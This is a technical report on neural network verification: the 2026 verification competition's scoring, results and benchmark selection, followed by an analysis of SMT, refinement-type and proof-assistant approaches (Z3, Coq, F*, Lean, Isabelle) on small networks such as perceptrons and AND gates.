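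Anyone can propose a benchmark, which is a set of related tasks, and the proposer sets each task's time limit. These limits should total no more than six hours, so a benchmark can have many short tasks or a few long ones. Benchmarks that receive votes from at least half the participants go into the regular track, and the others go into an extended track.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether it proves the claim or finds a counterexample. It gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. On one benchmark in 2026, NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 tasks correctly but scored zero because of 86 penalties. A tool earns no extra points for finishing before the time limit. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which gives a benchmark of 18 tasks the same weight as one of 1,080.

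VNN-LIB could not express a property that involves two copies of a network until the competition introduced VNN-LIB 2.0 in 2026. Users can now write many global claims directly, but solvers still have to do the larger search.

### The scores

The regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks. α,β-CROWN came first, settling 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 claims proved and 1,182 refuted. Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 3,108, ahead of PyRAT with 2,679 and NeuralSAT with 2,637. Vibecheck's two developers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write it over two months. The tool drew no penalties.

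The 2025 competition had seven scored tools and 16 regular benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 tasks, proving 1,493 and refuting 1,082, while NeuralSAT settled 2,437. Totals were higher in 2026, but the regular track had grown by half, so the increase doesn't measure progress. In both years, the organisers listed benchmarks for tracking year-to-year progress as a future idea.

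A simple tool called SuperSimple gives a sense of how much of this work is difficult. It tries a PGD attack and then linear bound propagation, but it never splits a claim into cases, as branch and bound does. In 2026 it settled 1,551 tasks (46%), mostly by refuting claims. Branch and bound makes the most difference on true claims. SuperSimple proved only 544 of these, while α,β-CROWN, which uses branch and bound, proved 1,982.

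### From 4,000 parameters to 138 million

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on nine of the 2026 benchmarks. "Inputs" is the number of input values that may vary. Some time limits are averages.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
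| ViT (small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CORA (images) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TLL (synthetic) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 10 min | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 17 min | 8 | 12 | 1 |
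| VGG16 (photos) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

safeNLP is the largest benchmark by number of tasks. A language model called Sentence-BERT first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons then sorts the result into one of two classes. One of the two networks in the benchmark, for example, recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The proposers reworded each sentence in ways that kept its meaning and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The claim is that every point in the box gets the same class as the original. It was false for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, even though the proposers had trained the networks to resist attacks inside such boxes. SuperSimple found all 662 counterexamples but proved only 161 of the 418 true claims.

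These proofs cover only the small classifier, not Sentence-BERT, so they give no guarantee for a rewording that Sentence-BERT places outside the box. Also, a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

The nine CORA networks all have seven layers of 250 neurons, but differ in their training and in the images they classify. The proposers set a short time limit, arguing that verification that takes days is hard to justify in practice. Most of the claims were false. SuperSimple came close to the winner here, proving 21 claims to α,β-CROWN's 25, so 30 seconds of case splitting added little.

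VGG16, a well-known photo classifier, is the largest network in the competition. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it, and three other tools proved at least 15. The perturbations range from changing a single pixel to changing every value in the image. When only one pixel can change, just three of the 150,528 inputs vary, and most of the network's neurons probably stay active or stay inactive throughout. It is therefore accurate to say that a tool verified a network with 138 million parameters, but readers can't judge how hard that was without knowing the perturbation.

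The TLL and cGAN networks contain up to 67 and 68 million parameters, yet they have only two and five inputs, few enough for a solver to split the input region. (The TLL networks are also easier than their size suggests, because many of their weights are zero.)

### Perturbation, width and training

The cleanest evidence on perturbation size is still from 2017, because only the radius changed. At one ACAS Xu input, Reluplex proved local robustness at all five radii that its developers tried:

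| Radius | Time |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 s |
| 0.025 | 221 s |
| 0.05 | 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | 14,560 s |

A tenfold increase in radius made the proof about 2,400 times slower, because looser bounds leave more phases undecided. Benchmark proposers often keep perturbations very small. In MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of MetaRoom's 100 claims.

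The kind of perturbation also matters, as does using a method designed for it. With five pixels free to change, Deng and colleagues' few-pixel verifier proved 87% of the candidate claims about fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, while the best earlier tool proved 43%. For convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, the figures were 86% and 61%. These were small classifiers, and the gain came entirely from the algorithm.

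Konstantin Kaulen's contribution to the 2026 competition comes closest to separating the effect of width from the other factors. Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with a certified training method, which propagates bounds through the network during training and penalises the network when those bounds are too loose to prove robustness. Kaulen then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the results below, certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust.

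| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

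On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photos, widening the network more than doubled the number of timeouts at radius 2/255 but did not change it at 8/255. The wide network at 2/255 classifies more images correctly than the narrower one but has lower certified accuracy. Some of the uncertified images may well be robust, since the verifier ran out of time on 14% of them.

The larger radius has fewer timeouts, which seems to contradict the Reluplex measurements, but Kaulen trained a separate network for each radius. Training for 8/255 probably pushes a network much harder towards weights that give tight bounds, and accuracy falls from 84% to 57% as a result. Lower accuracy also removes some of the work, since a misclassified image is its own counterexample. It can't fully explain the difference, though, because timeouts on the standard network also fall from about 8% to about 2% of correctly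 classified images.

Training can make a network easier to verify without changing its size. After ordinary training, little may be provable about a network, as with the clothing classifier of Casadio and colleagues. Many competition networks were given more than ordinary training. The developers of the CIFAR-100 networks used CROWN's bounds during training, and the developers of the ViT and safeNLP networks trained them against attacks.

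Networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. ReluSplitter rewrites a network into an equivalent one in which more neurons have an undecided phase. Its developers, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, use it to make existing benchmarks harder. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 tasks that Li and Nguyen submitted in 2026, while NeuralSAT settled 90% and PyRAT 78%.

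### Transformers and networks in use

Transformers, the design behind current language models, are harder for these methods than ReLU networks. They multiply computed values by each other and use softmax, a function built from exponentials, so fixing phases doesn't make them linear. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the ViT benchmark, deliberately kept the benchmark's two image transformers small. They have two or three layers, with one standard operation replaced by a simpler one. Both classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the benchmark uses a radius of only 1/255.

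α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 claims and Vibecheck proved 111. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, which would be a large advance if every verdict is right. There are reasons for caution. ACT settled only 6 of the 180 CORA tasks and drew ten penalties on other benchmarks. The ViT benchmark is also unlikely to expose a false proof, because its proposers removed images for which a strong attack had found a counterexample. They warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers for this reason.

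The cGAN benchmark also includes vision transformers, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of its 21 tasks. But only five inputs can vary in a cGAN claim, while every pixel of a small photo can vary in a ViT claim.

Daggitt (2026) remarks in slides that even small neural networks have tens of millions of parameters. VGG16 has well over that number, and the ViT networks have hundreds of times fewer. Language models are far larger than VGG16. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,270 times as many. No benchmark in the 2026 competition comes near that size. The safeNLP proposers suggest the more modest goal of verifying a small network that screens the inputs to a large unverified system.

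### Why a score is not a success rate

The competition compares tools fairly on the same tasks, with equal-cost hardware and fixed time limits, but the overall ranking doesn't show how much a tool's results vary between benchmarks. For example, nnenum finished eleventh in 2026 but matched the winner on two benchmarks, including one from the aerospace company Collins on predicting when aircraft parts will wear out. For someone with a particular network to verify, results on similar networks are more useful than the overall ranking. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, alone or with collaborators, although the participants voted on which ones to include.

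Benchmark proposers choose tasks in ways that both raise and lower the share solvers settle, so that share doesn't estimate how many real networks solvers can verify. Proposers shrink networks, choose small radii and use robust training, all of which make success more likely. They also remove easy tasks to keep a benchmark informative. The CIFAR-100 proposers, for instance, dropped every image that plain CROWN could verify.

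Kaulen's networks show how much this selection can matter. α,β-CROWN settled 95% of all 60,000 combinations of the six networks and their test images. For the competition, Kaulen picked 60 of these combinations, favouring slow ones and including 18 on which α,β-CROWN had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 63% of the 60, with a time limit of about six minutes each instead of 1,000 seconds. The 95% figure is the better estimate for these six networks because it covers whole test sets. An estimate for networks in general use would need a representative sample, which the competition doesn't provide because it collects its networks through proposals and votes.

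## Refinement types, and a trial of Z3, Coq and F* on one perceptron

The competition's verifiers take the network in one file and the claim in another, and neither file contains the program that will run the network. Some programming-language researchers prefer to write everything in one language, so that a proof refers directly to the network the program uses. In 2019, Komendantskaya and colleagues at Heriot-Watt University tried three set-ups on the same tiny network: Z3 called from Python, the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq), and F*.

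They wanted to know, partly for teaching, which tools the master's students in AI and robotics at their new lab could use. These students typically knew Python but not Coq. The trial was a demonstration on a single neuron, without timings, but they drew the general conclusion that automated proving suits the robustness of individual networks, while interactive proving is "largely unusable" for that purpose and better suited to general theorems.

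### The perceptron

A perceptron, in this trial, is one neuron with a step as its activation function. It outputs 1 if its weighted sum, including the bias, is at least 0, and otherwise it outputs 0. This one had two inputs, A and B, and its training data was the truth table of the logical "and". Training in Python produced the sum

0.19388244·A + 0.19471828·B − 0.18375655.

The claim to prove was that the output is 1 whenever both inputs are above 0.7, so an attacker may lower each input by less than 0.3 from its ideal value of 1. The proof takes one line by hand. Both weights are positive, so the sum stays above its value at A = B = 0.7, which is about 0.088.

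Unfortunately, the trained perceptron does not compute "and". If A = 1 and B = 0, the sum is about 0.194 − 0.184 = 0.010, so the output is 1 where the truth table has 0. The same happens if A = 0 and B = 1, so on true-or-false inputs the perceptron computes "or". The rounded weights that Komendantskaya and colleagues entered in Coq and F* don't repair this. Their robustness claim is still true, because it concerns only inputs near (1, 1), but a perceptron that always outputs 1 would satisfy it just as well. They also mention 0.5·A + 0.5·B − 0.9 as a suitable solution. That one does compute "and", but it fails the robustness claim, since the sum at (0.7, 0.7) is −0.2. (A + B − 1.2 would meet both requirements.)

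### Z3 as a source of test points

In the Python version, Z3 generated test inputs without receiving the perceptron's weights. The script gave Z3 two real variables and restricted them to values between 0.7 and 1.5 that were also on a "ladder", a finite list of allowed values. Z3 returned a point that met these conditions, and Python ran the perceptron on it. The script then excluded that point and repeated the query until no points were left. Without the ladder, the loop would never end, because the region contains infinitely many points. But the ladder leaves gaps, so someone has to prove by hand that a failure between the points would imply a failure at one of them.

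The ladder in the published code runs from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Only six of its values are 0.7 or more, which gives 36 test points. Most of the region up to 1.5 therefore lies outside the grid. The one-line proof above still provides a covering argument, but it needs only the corner (0.7, 0.7), so the other 35 points are redundant. No such shortcut exists for deep networks. Komendantskaya and colleagues point out that a 2017 system for deep image classifiers, by Huang and colleagues, uses this general approach but lacks the covering proof.

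They also had trouble converting Z3's output to Python numbers. When they asked Z3 for 10 decimal places instead of 20, it returned "0.9500000000?", with a question mark to show that digits were missing, and Python could not read this as a number.

From all this they concluded that the method cannot, even in principle, prove properties of the implemented network directly, and that Z3 called from Python will always be limited to generating data for Python to test. This is too strong. Z3 can't read a Python object, but a script can copy the weights out of the object and into the formula:

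A ≥ 0.7

B ≥ 0.7

0.19388244·A + 0.19471828·B − 0.18375655 < 0

These constraints have no solution. Z3 can prove this without a ladder, even if the region has no upper limit, because linear real arithmetic is decidable.

The technique predates 2019. Reluplex encoded whole networks in 2017, and the blog post *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to*, from the same year, describes combining the network and the property in one linear real arithmetic formula. Python users can do the same with Z3. *Lantern*, a package from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, translates certain networks built in the machine-learning library PyTorch into Z3 formulas. In *Stupid Z3Py Tricks Strikes Back*, Zucker works through a small network built in Keras, another machine-learning library, with one input and ReLU layers of 20 and 25 neurons.

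The weakness in the Python trial therefore came from leaving the network out of the query. One objection still holds. The formula is a copy of the network, so the proof applies to the copy, and it assumes exact real numbers where Python computes in floating point. The F* version has the same limitation. Its weights (0.194 and 0.195) and bias (0.184) were typed in by hand and rounded to three decimals.

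### Why Coq got stuck

Komendantskaya and colleagues defined a neuron in Coq as a record with fields for the weights, the bias and so on, together with conditions such as "every weight lies between −1 and 1". Anyone who constructs a neuron has to prove that it meets these conditions. With this definition, the researchers could prove a lemma that, for every neuron and every list of inputs, adding the neuron's next output to a list of zeros and ones gives another list of zeros and ones. This lemma can't be stated in a network verifier, which handles only one network at a time. The proof takes a few lines and has two cases, depending on whether the neuron reaches its threshold.

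When they asked Coq to compute the concrete perceptron's output for the inputs 1 and 1, it printed a few hundred lines of partly evaluated code instead of a number. They then tried and failed to prove by simplification that this output is 1. They blamed the way Coq evaluates functions.

The printed code suggests a simpler cause, since evaluation stopped at the name "Perceptron". Komendantskaya and colleagues had introduced the perceptron as a lemma and closed it with the command Qed. According to a post from EPFL, the Swiss university, Coq treats anything closed with Qed as opaque, so computation leaves the name untouched, much as it would an axiom. This is reasonable for a theorem, because usually only its statement is needed afterwards. But the "proof" of this lemma was the list of weights, so after Qed, Coq could use only the fact that the perceptron is some neuron that meets the conditions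 in the record.

That is too little to prove the claim, because other neurons of the same type violate it. For example, a neuron with weights of 0.1 and 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5 can output 0 for the inputs 1 and 1. No tactic could have proved the lemma in that form. Closing the definition with the command Defined fixes this by leaving the weights visible. Coq then only has to check that 0.2 + 0.2 is at least 0.2 (the rounded weights and threshold), and the output should be 1.

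Even the repaired lemma would cover only one input. The Coq version takes natural numbers as inputs and treats every nonzero number as "on", so it cannot express an input of 0.7. Komendantskaya and colleagues chose rational weights because real numbers are awkward in Coq. That is a fair objection to computing with real numbers, but proving a linear inequality about them is much easier. *Micromega*, a chapter by Besson and Makarov in the manual for a Coq release older than the trial, describes the tactic lra, a decision procedure for linear real and rational arithmetic. The current Rocq manual still lists it.

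With real inputs and the rounded weights, Coq's lra tactic would have to show that 0.2·A + 0.2·B ≥ 0.2 whenever A ≥ 0.7 and B ≥ 0.7. It can multiply each assumption by 0.2 and add the results to get 0.2·A + 0.2·B ≥ 0.28. The tactic finds the multipliers, and Coq checks the arithmetic. Aleksandrov and Völlinger (2023), in *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq*, later modelled whole ReLU networks with this tactic in mind.

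So the perceptron gives no reason to call interactive proving unusable for individual networks, but their size may be one. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues report in *Vehicle* that the largest network verified purely in a proof assistant has a few hundred neurons, while specialised solvers can handle up to millions.

### From a refinement type to a formula

F* is a functional programming language from Microsoft that has dependent types and passes much of its proving to Z3. The neuron record looked almost the same as in Coq, but with real numbers. Komendantskaya (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks for the masses*, gives the robustness claim as an assertion inside the F* program:

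for all m and n: if m ≥ 0.5 and n ≥ 0.5, then the perceptron's output for [m; n] is 1.

Z3 proved it without help from the programmer. The region is larger than the one in the Python trial and has no upper limit.

The same claim can be a refinement type. In simplified notation, it gives the perceptron the type

{a : real | a ≥ 0.5} → {b : real | b ≥ 0.5} → {r : int | r = 1}.

To check a function against this type, the type checker treats a and b as unknown numbers and assumes the conditions on them. It then needs to know what the function returns. In the Coq version, a short recursive function goes through the lists of weights and inputs and adds up the sum. If the F* version works the same way, unfolding that function twice leaves a comparison, and the output is 1 exactly when 0.194·a + 0.195·b ≥ 0.184. The claim has now become

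for all a and b: if a ≥ 0.5 and b ≥ 0.5, then 0.194·a + 0.195·b ≥ 0.184.

Z3 searches for values that violate the constraint. None exist, because the left-hand side is always at least 0.1945, so Z3 returns UNSAT and the program type-checks.

Network verifiers start from a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, which Cordeiro and colleagues call P and Q. A refinement type attaches the same P to the argument and the same Q to the result, so the proof is no easier. But the programmer only has to state the claim in its natural "for all" form, and the compiler writes the query by negating the claim and translating the network.

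The division of labour also differs from Coq's. With lra, an untrusted search produces evidence and Coq checks it. In F*, nobody checks Z3. The language's developers explain in *Interfacing with an SMT solver*, a chapter of the F* book, that when Z3 declares a formula valid, F* accepts it without ever constructing a proof, and so trusts both its own translation into logic and Z3. (Dafny, the language in which Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier, relies on an SMT solver in a similar way.)

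In Komendantskaya's slides, F* also rejected a separate lemma stating that the output is 1 for the inputs 1.0 and 1.0. The arithmetic was probably not at fault, although she took the rejection as a sign that computing is still hard in F*. The assertion that Z3 had already proved includes this case, since 1 is more than 0.5, and the error message is about a mismatch between the lemma's declared type and its definition.

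The F* result may prove little about robustness in general. The perceptron is a single neuron with a step activation, so Z3 has only one linear inequality to solve once the recursion is gone. With no hidden layers, the solver has no ReLU phases to choose between.

### StarChild's AND gate

*StarChild*, a small library from Wen Kokke's code repository, takes the F* approach further. It supports feed-forward networks with ReLU, sigmoid and softmax activations. Its types record the size of each layer, and a script converts some Keras models into F* files. The README's main example is again an AND gate, but this time the claims cover all four rows of the truth table.

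The gate is one neuron, with the weight 228300/13 on both inputs, the bias −337910/13 and an activation labelled Sigmoid. Its weighted sum is

z = (228300·(x1 + x2) − 337910)/13.

An input counts as true if it is within ε = 0.24 of 1, and as false if it is within 0.24 of 0. Four "for all" assertions require the output to be exactly 1 if both inputs are true, and exactly 0 in the other cases. The table gives the values of z that these assertions allow, and the output of a real sigmoid at the allowed value closest to zero.

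| Inputs | x1 + x2 | z | Asserted output | Real sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both true | 1.52 to 2.48 | at least 700.5 | 1 | just below 1 |
| one true, one false | 0.52 to 1.48 | at most −2 | 0 | up to 0.119 |
| both false | −0.48 to 0.48 | at most −17,563 | 0 | just above 0 |

The middle row can't be right for a real sigmoid. With inputs of 0.24 and 1.24, the sum x1 + x2 is 1.48, and

z = (337884 − 337910)/13 = −2.

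The sigmoid of −2 is about 0.119, but the assertion requires 0. A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so all four assertions would be false. Rounding might turn an output like 10^−300 into 0, but not 0.119, and F*'s real numbers are exact anyway. If Z3 proved these assertions, as the README reports, the function labelled Sigmoid must be some other function.

The value −2 hints that the function follows the sigmoid's tangent at zero, the line z/4 + 1/2, and stays flat at 0 and 1 beyond the points where the line reaches those values. The line reaches 0 at exactly z = −2, and such a function would satisfy all four assertions, with no margin at −2. It would also be piecewise linear, which suits Z3. This is an inference from the numbers, because the README does not define the function, and a plain step at zero would also satisfy the assertions.

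The substitution hardly matters for this gate if a user reads any output of at least 0.5 as "true". A real sigmoid is at least 0.5 exactly when z is at least 0, and the table shows that z has the right sign in every case. The real gate therefore always gives the right class, although its outputs are not exactly 0 and 1. An assertion about z itself would have been safer, because z is linear and needs no substitute. The argument fails in a deeper network, where a hidden neuron's output feeds into other neurons and an error of 0.119 could change the final class.

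ε also couldn't be much larger, because no single neuron of this kind could satisfy the robustness condition at ε = 0.25. The point (0.75, 0.75) would then count as two true inputs, but it is the midpoint of (0.25, 1.25) and (1.25, 0.25), each of which counts as one true and one false. The weighted sum at a midpoint is the average of the sums at the two ends, so it can't be above the threshold when both of those are below it.

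Lazuli is a companion library for Liquid Haskell, which adds refinement types to the language Haskell. The README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Lazuli* page, uses the same gate with its weights rounded to one decimal, and a smaller ε of 0.1. Here the claims really are refinement types. Truthy is the type of numbers between 0.9 and 1.1, Falsy is the type of numbers between −0.1 and 0.1, and TRUE is the type of Booleans that equal True. A test with the type

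Falsy → Truthy → TRUE

runs the network on its two arguments and compares the output with 0. If it passes the type checker, the comparison succeeds for every such pair of inputs. The definitions as printed contain a slip, however: they introduce a variable v and then put the condition on x. A type is a specification that somebody has to write correctly, just like a solver query.

*Amethyst*, a third library in the series, works from Agda, and its robustness claim is more careful. Its AND gate has weights of 50 and a bias of −75, and with ε = 0.2 the output only has to be within 0.2 of the right value. In the worst cases z is −5 or 5, where a real sigmoid gives 0.007 or 0.993, so the claim is also true of the real function. Amethyst still seems to use a substitute for the sigmoid. According to the README, the gate returns exactly 0.0 for the inputs 0 and 1, but z is −25 there and a real sigmoid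 gives about 10^−11, which floating point can easily represent.

### Why F* fails on a larger network

StarChild comes with two models trained on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small clothing pictures. Its developers report that F* "chokes up when type checking the larger of the models". They don't give that model's size, but a file name in the README describes a network with 100 inputs, 64 ReLU neurons and 10 softmax outputs. Such a network would have about 7,100 parameters, roughly half as many as one of the ACAS Xu networks that current verifiers handle easily.

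The failure is in type checking the model, so F* may never have reached a robustness claim. A likely reason is the way the library stores weights. In *CheckINN*, which presents a neural network library for the theorem prover Imandra, Desmartin, Passmore and colleagues (2022) credit the F* work with checking matrix dimensions through refinement types. They also say it stores a matrix as a list of lists, a design they found inefficient for proofs in Imandra because reaching one element means unfolding several layers of recursion. The AND gate has only two weights to unfold, while a layer with 100 inputs and 64 neurons has 6,400.

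*Structure of this book*, the outline of the F* book, explains that F* deliberately limits how far Z3 may unfold recursive definitions, through a setting called fuel. Once the fuel runs out, Z3 has no further information about the function, and this alone can make the proof of a true claim fail. More fuel leads to larger formulas and a longer search.

The logic is a further problem, because the queries that F* sends to Z3 go well beyond linear real arithmetic and include general rules about lists and functions. The F* developers note that finding proofs in this logic is undecidable, so Z3 must rely on heuristics. They also note that automation that works well on small examples can become slow or unpredictable as programs grow. Amethyst avoids some of these problems by writing its own solver queries, which its developers describe as far more concise than those of StarChild and Lazuli.

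Even with a perfect translation, Z3 would still have to handle the ReLU neurons. Sixty-four of them have 2^64, or about 18 billion billion, combinations of phases. Z3 lacks the shortcuts that network verifiers use for ReLU, such as bound propagation, so it has to handle a large number of "or" conditions. It also calculates with exact fractions, which is slow. F* doesn't cause this difficulty, since Z3 failed on the simple ACAS Xu queries in the Reluplex tests without any F* encoding. Softmax isn't linear either, but a claim about the predicted class can leave out a final softmax because softmax doesn't change which output is largest.

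Some of these obstacles may now be easier to remove. The F* book's outline also reports that since late 2025 AI agents have been able to automate large program proofs in F*. An agent could write lemmas that carry bounds from one layer to the next, so that Z3 checks many small queries instead of one huge one. This would mean rebuilding part of a network verifier inside F*. Amethyst's developers planned a more direct approach, which was to send the queries to a solver made for networks, and they listed support for Marabou as pending.

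## Manual proofs about networks in proof assistants

F* leaves the search for a proof to Z3, while in a proof assistant a person writes the argument. The person can use induction and prove theorems about every network of a given kind, which no network verifier accepts as a query. Researchers have mostly used proof assistants to prove general facts about networks, and the trained networks they have proved robust this way are tiny.

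### Turning a network into a definition

To prove anything about a network, a user must first define it in the proof assistant's language. Usually, each layer is a function and the network is the composition of its layers. Projects differ mainly in how they store the weights, how they track sizes, and which kind of number they use.

Bagnall and Stewart's *Certifying the True Error* presents MLCert, a 2019 Coq system that defines networks recursively instead of in layers. A network is either an input, a ReLU applied to a network, or a weighted sum of networks. In the toy example, f2 is a ReLU applied to a sum of x1 with weight −1 and x2 with weight 1. This form suits Coq, which accepts a function only if it can verify that the function always finishes. Evaluating a network always finishes because each step moves to a smaller part of it.

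CheckINN, the Imandra library, can store a matrix as a list of rows, as a function from a row and column number to a weight, or as a record. Desmartin and colleagues found that lists work best for general theorems because induction on a list is simple. One proves the claim for the empty list, then shows that adding an element preserves it. Functions work better for a particular network because they avoid slow list lookups.

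Sizes are easiest to track with dependent types, which MLCert uses for its vectors. Isabelle/HOL has no dependent types. In *Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2026), a library for Isabelle/HOL, the prediction function returns "None" if the input has the wrong length. For some theorems, the library works around the lack of dependent types with a matrix type that takes two other types as parameters. The number of elements in the first type gives the number of rows, and the number in the second gives the number of columns. CheckINN's list version reports a size error only when the network runs.

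Trained weights are floating-point numbers, which are awkward to reason about. The Isabelle library imports a network from the machine-learning framework TensorFlow and turns each weight into an exact fraction, such as −28655481338500977/100000000000000000. Isabelle then calculates with exact real numbers. In one example, Brucker and Stell check that the imported network's outputs on four test inputs are within 0.001 of TensorFlow's. This is good evidence that the import worked, but not a proof that the two versions agree on every input. One of CheckINN's automatic methods accepts only integers, so Desmartin and colleagues had to round the weights first, which produces a different network.

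### The toy network in Lean

The robustness claim about the toy network fits in a few lines of Lean:

```
theorem toy (x1 x2 : ℝ) (a : 0 ≤ x1) (b : x1 ≤ 1)
    (c : 0 ≤ x2) (d : x2 ≤ 1) :
    2 * max 0 (x2 - x1) - max 0 (2 * x1 + x2) < 3/2 := by
  rcases max_cases 0 (x2 - x1) with ⟨h, h'⟩ | ⟨h, h'⟩ <;>
  rcases max_cases 0 (2 * x1 + x2) with ⟨k, k'⟩ | ⟨k, k'⟩ <;>
  linarith
```

The first three lines state the theorem, with "max 0" for ReLU. Each line that starts with "rcases" splits the proof into two cases, one for each phase of a neuron. The last line applies linarith, Lean's counterpart to Coq's lra, to all four cases.

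The original hand proof covered the two cases in which f1's neuron is active. The other two require 2·x1 + x2 ≤ 0, which happens in the square only at (0, 0), where y = 0. The hand proof skipped them by first showing that 2·x1 + x2 can't be negative.

None of the four cases needs the assumption x1 ≤ 1, so deleting it gives a stronger theorem that covers a strip extending infinitely to the right. Verifiers that rely on triangles can't handle such a region directly.

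The script would work for a larger network, but every extra "rcases" line doubles the number of cases. Twenty undecided neurons produce about a million cases, which would take nearly three hours to check at a hundredth of a second each, and thirty would take about four months.

A person can avoid splitting by proving a linear bound, such as y ≤ 1 − 3·x1 for the toy network. But linear bound propagation finds such bounds automatically, and proving them by hand would be tedious for a network with hundreds of neurons.

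### A small image classifier in Isabelle

Brucker and Stell (2023), in *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL*, demonstrated their approach on a network that classifies digits on a dot-matrix display. Their later library includes a smaller example with robustness proofs that are easy to follow. This network classifies a 2×2-pixel image, with pixel values from 0 (white) to 1 (black), as a horizontal line, a vertical line or neither. It has 4 inputs, 16 hidden neurons with a step activation, 3 outputs and about 130 parameters.

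The main lemma replaces the whole network with a short formula. The four pixels affect the result only through the number

y = 2·(x3 + 2·x2 + 4·x1 + 8·x0).

If y is above 5 and at most 7, or above 23 and at most 25, the network reports a line through x3 and x2 or through x1 and x0. If y is above 9 and at most 11, or above 19 and at most 21, it reports a line in the other direction. Otherwise it reports no line.

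Four robustness theorems follow, each with a one-line proof. One covers every picture in which x3 and x2 are between 0.96 and 1 while x1 and x0 are between 0 and 0.04. Over that region, y ranges from 5.76 to 6.96, so the class can't change. With a radius of 0.05 instead of 0.04, y could reach 7.2 and the claim would be false.

Two of the other theorems hold with no margin. One allows the picture x3 = 1, x2 = 0.05, x1 = 1, x0 = 0.05, where y is exactly 11, the largest value that still gives the right class. The theorem is true because Isabelle's real numbers are exact. But TensorFlow uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, and a rounding error could push y above 11.

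The network was unusually well suited to this kind of proof, because training rarely produces weights that reduce to 1, 2, 4 and 8. Another network in the library, with 9 inputs and 46 parameters, has weights like the long fraction quoted earlier. In the matrix version of its proofs, the classification theorems concern four particular images, and Isabelle proves them by running the network on each one, which adds Isabelle's code generator to the trusted base.

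### Theorems about all networks of a kind

A proof can cover a much larger network if it doesn't depend on the individual weights. MLCert is the clearest case. It concerns generalisation, meaning how well a network performs on new examples from the same source as its training data. Suppose the weights have P possible settings and there are m training examples. Bagnall and Stewart prove in Coq that the probability of the training accuracy exceeding the true accuracy by more than ε is at most

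P·e^(−2·ε²·m).

They applied this to networks trained in TensorFlow to recognise handwritten digits, each with 784 inputs, 10 hidden ReLU neurons and 7,940 weights. One network used only 2 bits per weight and classified 92.5% of its 240,000 training images correctly. The theorem guarantees a true accuracy of at least 77%, with a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. A second network used 16 bits per weight and reached 95.8% in training, but its guarantee is only 53%, because P is far larger. A related theorem, which uses 40,000 separate test images and does not depend on P, guarantees 91% for the first network and 94% for the second.

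The proof only counts the possible settings, so it holds for any training method. A Python script can generate the theorem and its proof for each new network. The Coq development does assume some facts without proof, including two textbook inequalities and the behaviour of floating-point operations.

This kind of guarantee implies nothing about robustness, though. A network could classify 94% of new images correctly even if every one of them had an adversarial example nearby.

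MLCert's bound also requires P to be finite. Bagnall and Stewart mention that this restriction could be removed using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise. Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues (2026) have since proved bounds of that type in *Lean formalization of generalization error bound by Rademacher complexity*.

A theorem in CheckINN is closer to robustness. It states that if all the weights in a fully connected network are positive, increasing the inputs never decreases any output. Imandra proved this for networks of every size by induction, after Desmartin and colleagues supplied two lemmas about single layers. (Their version also requires positive biases and inputs, which a proof on paper wouldn't need for ReLU.)

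This theorem makes robustness easy to check for such networks. If every input lies between a lower and an upper limit, each output lies between its values at those two limits, so running the network twice bounds the outputs for infinitely many inputs. The one-line proof about the 2019 perceptron relied on the same idea, since both of the perceptron's weights were positive. But the theorem doesn't apply to the toy network or to most trained networks, because they also have negative weights.

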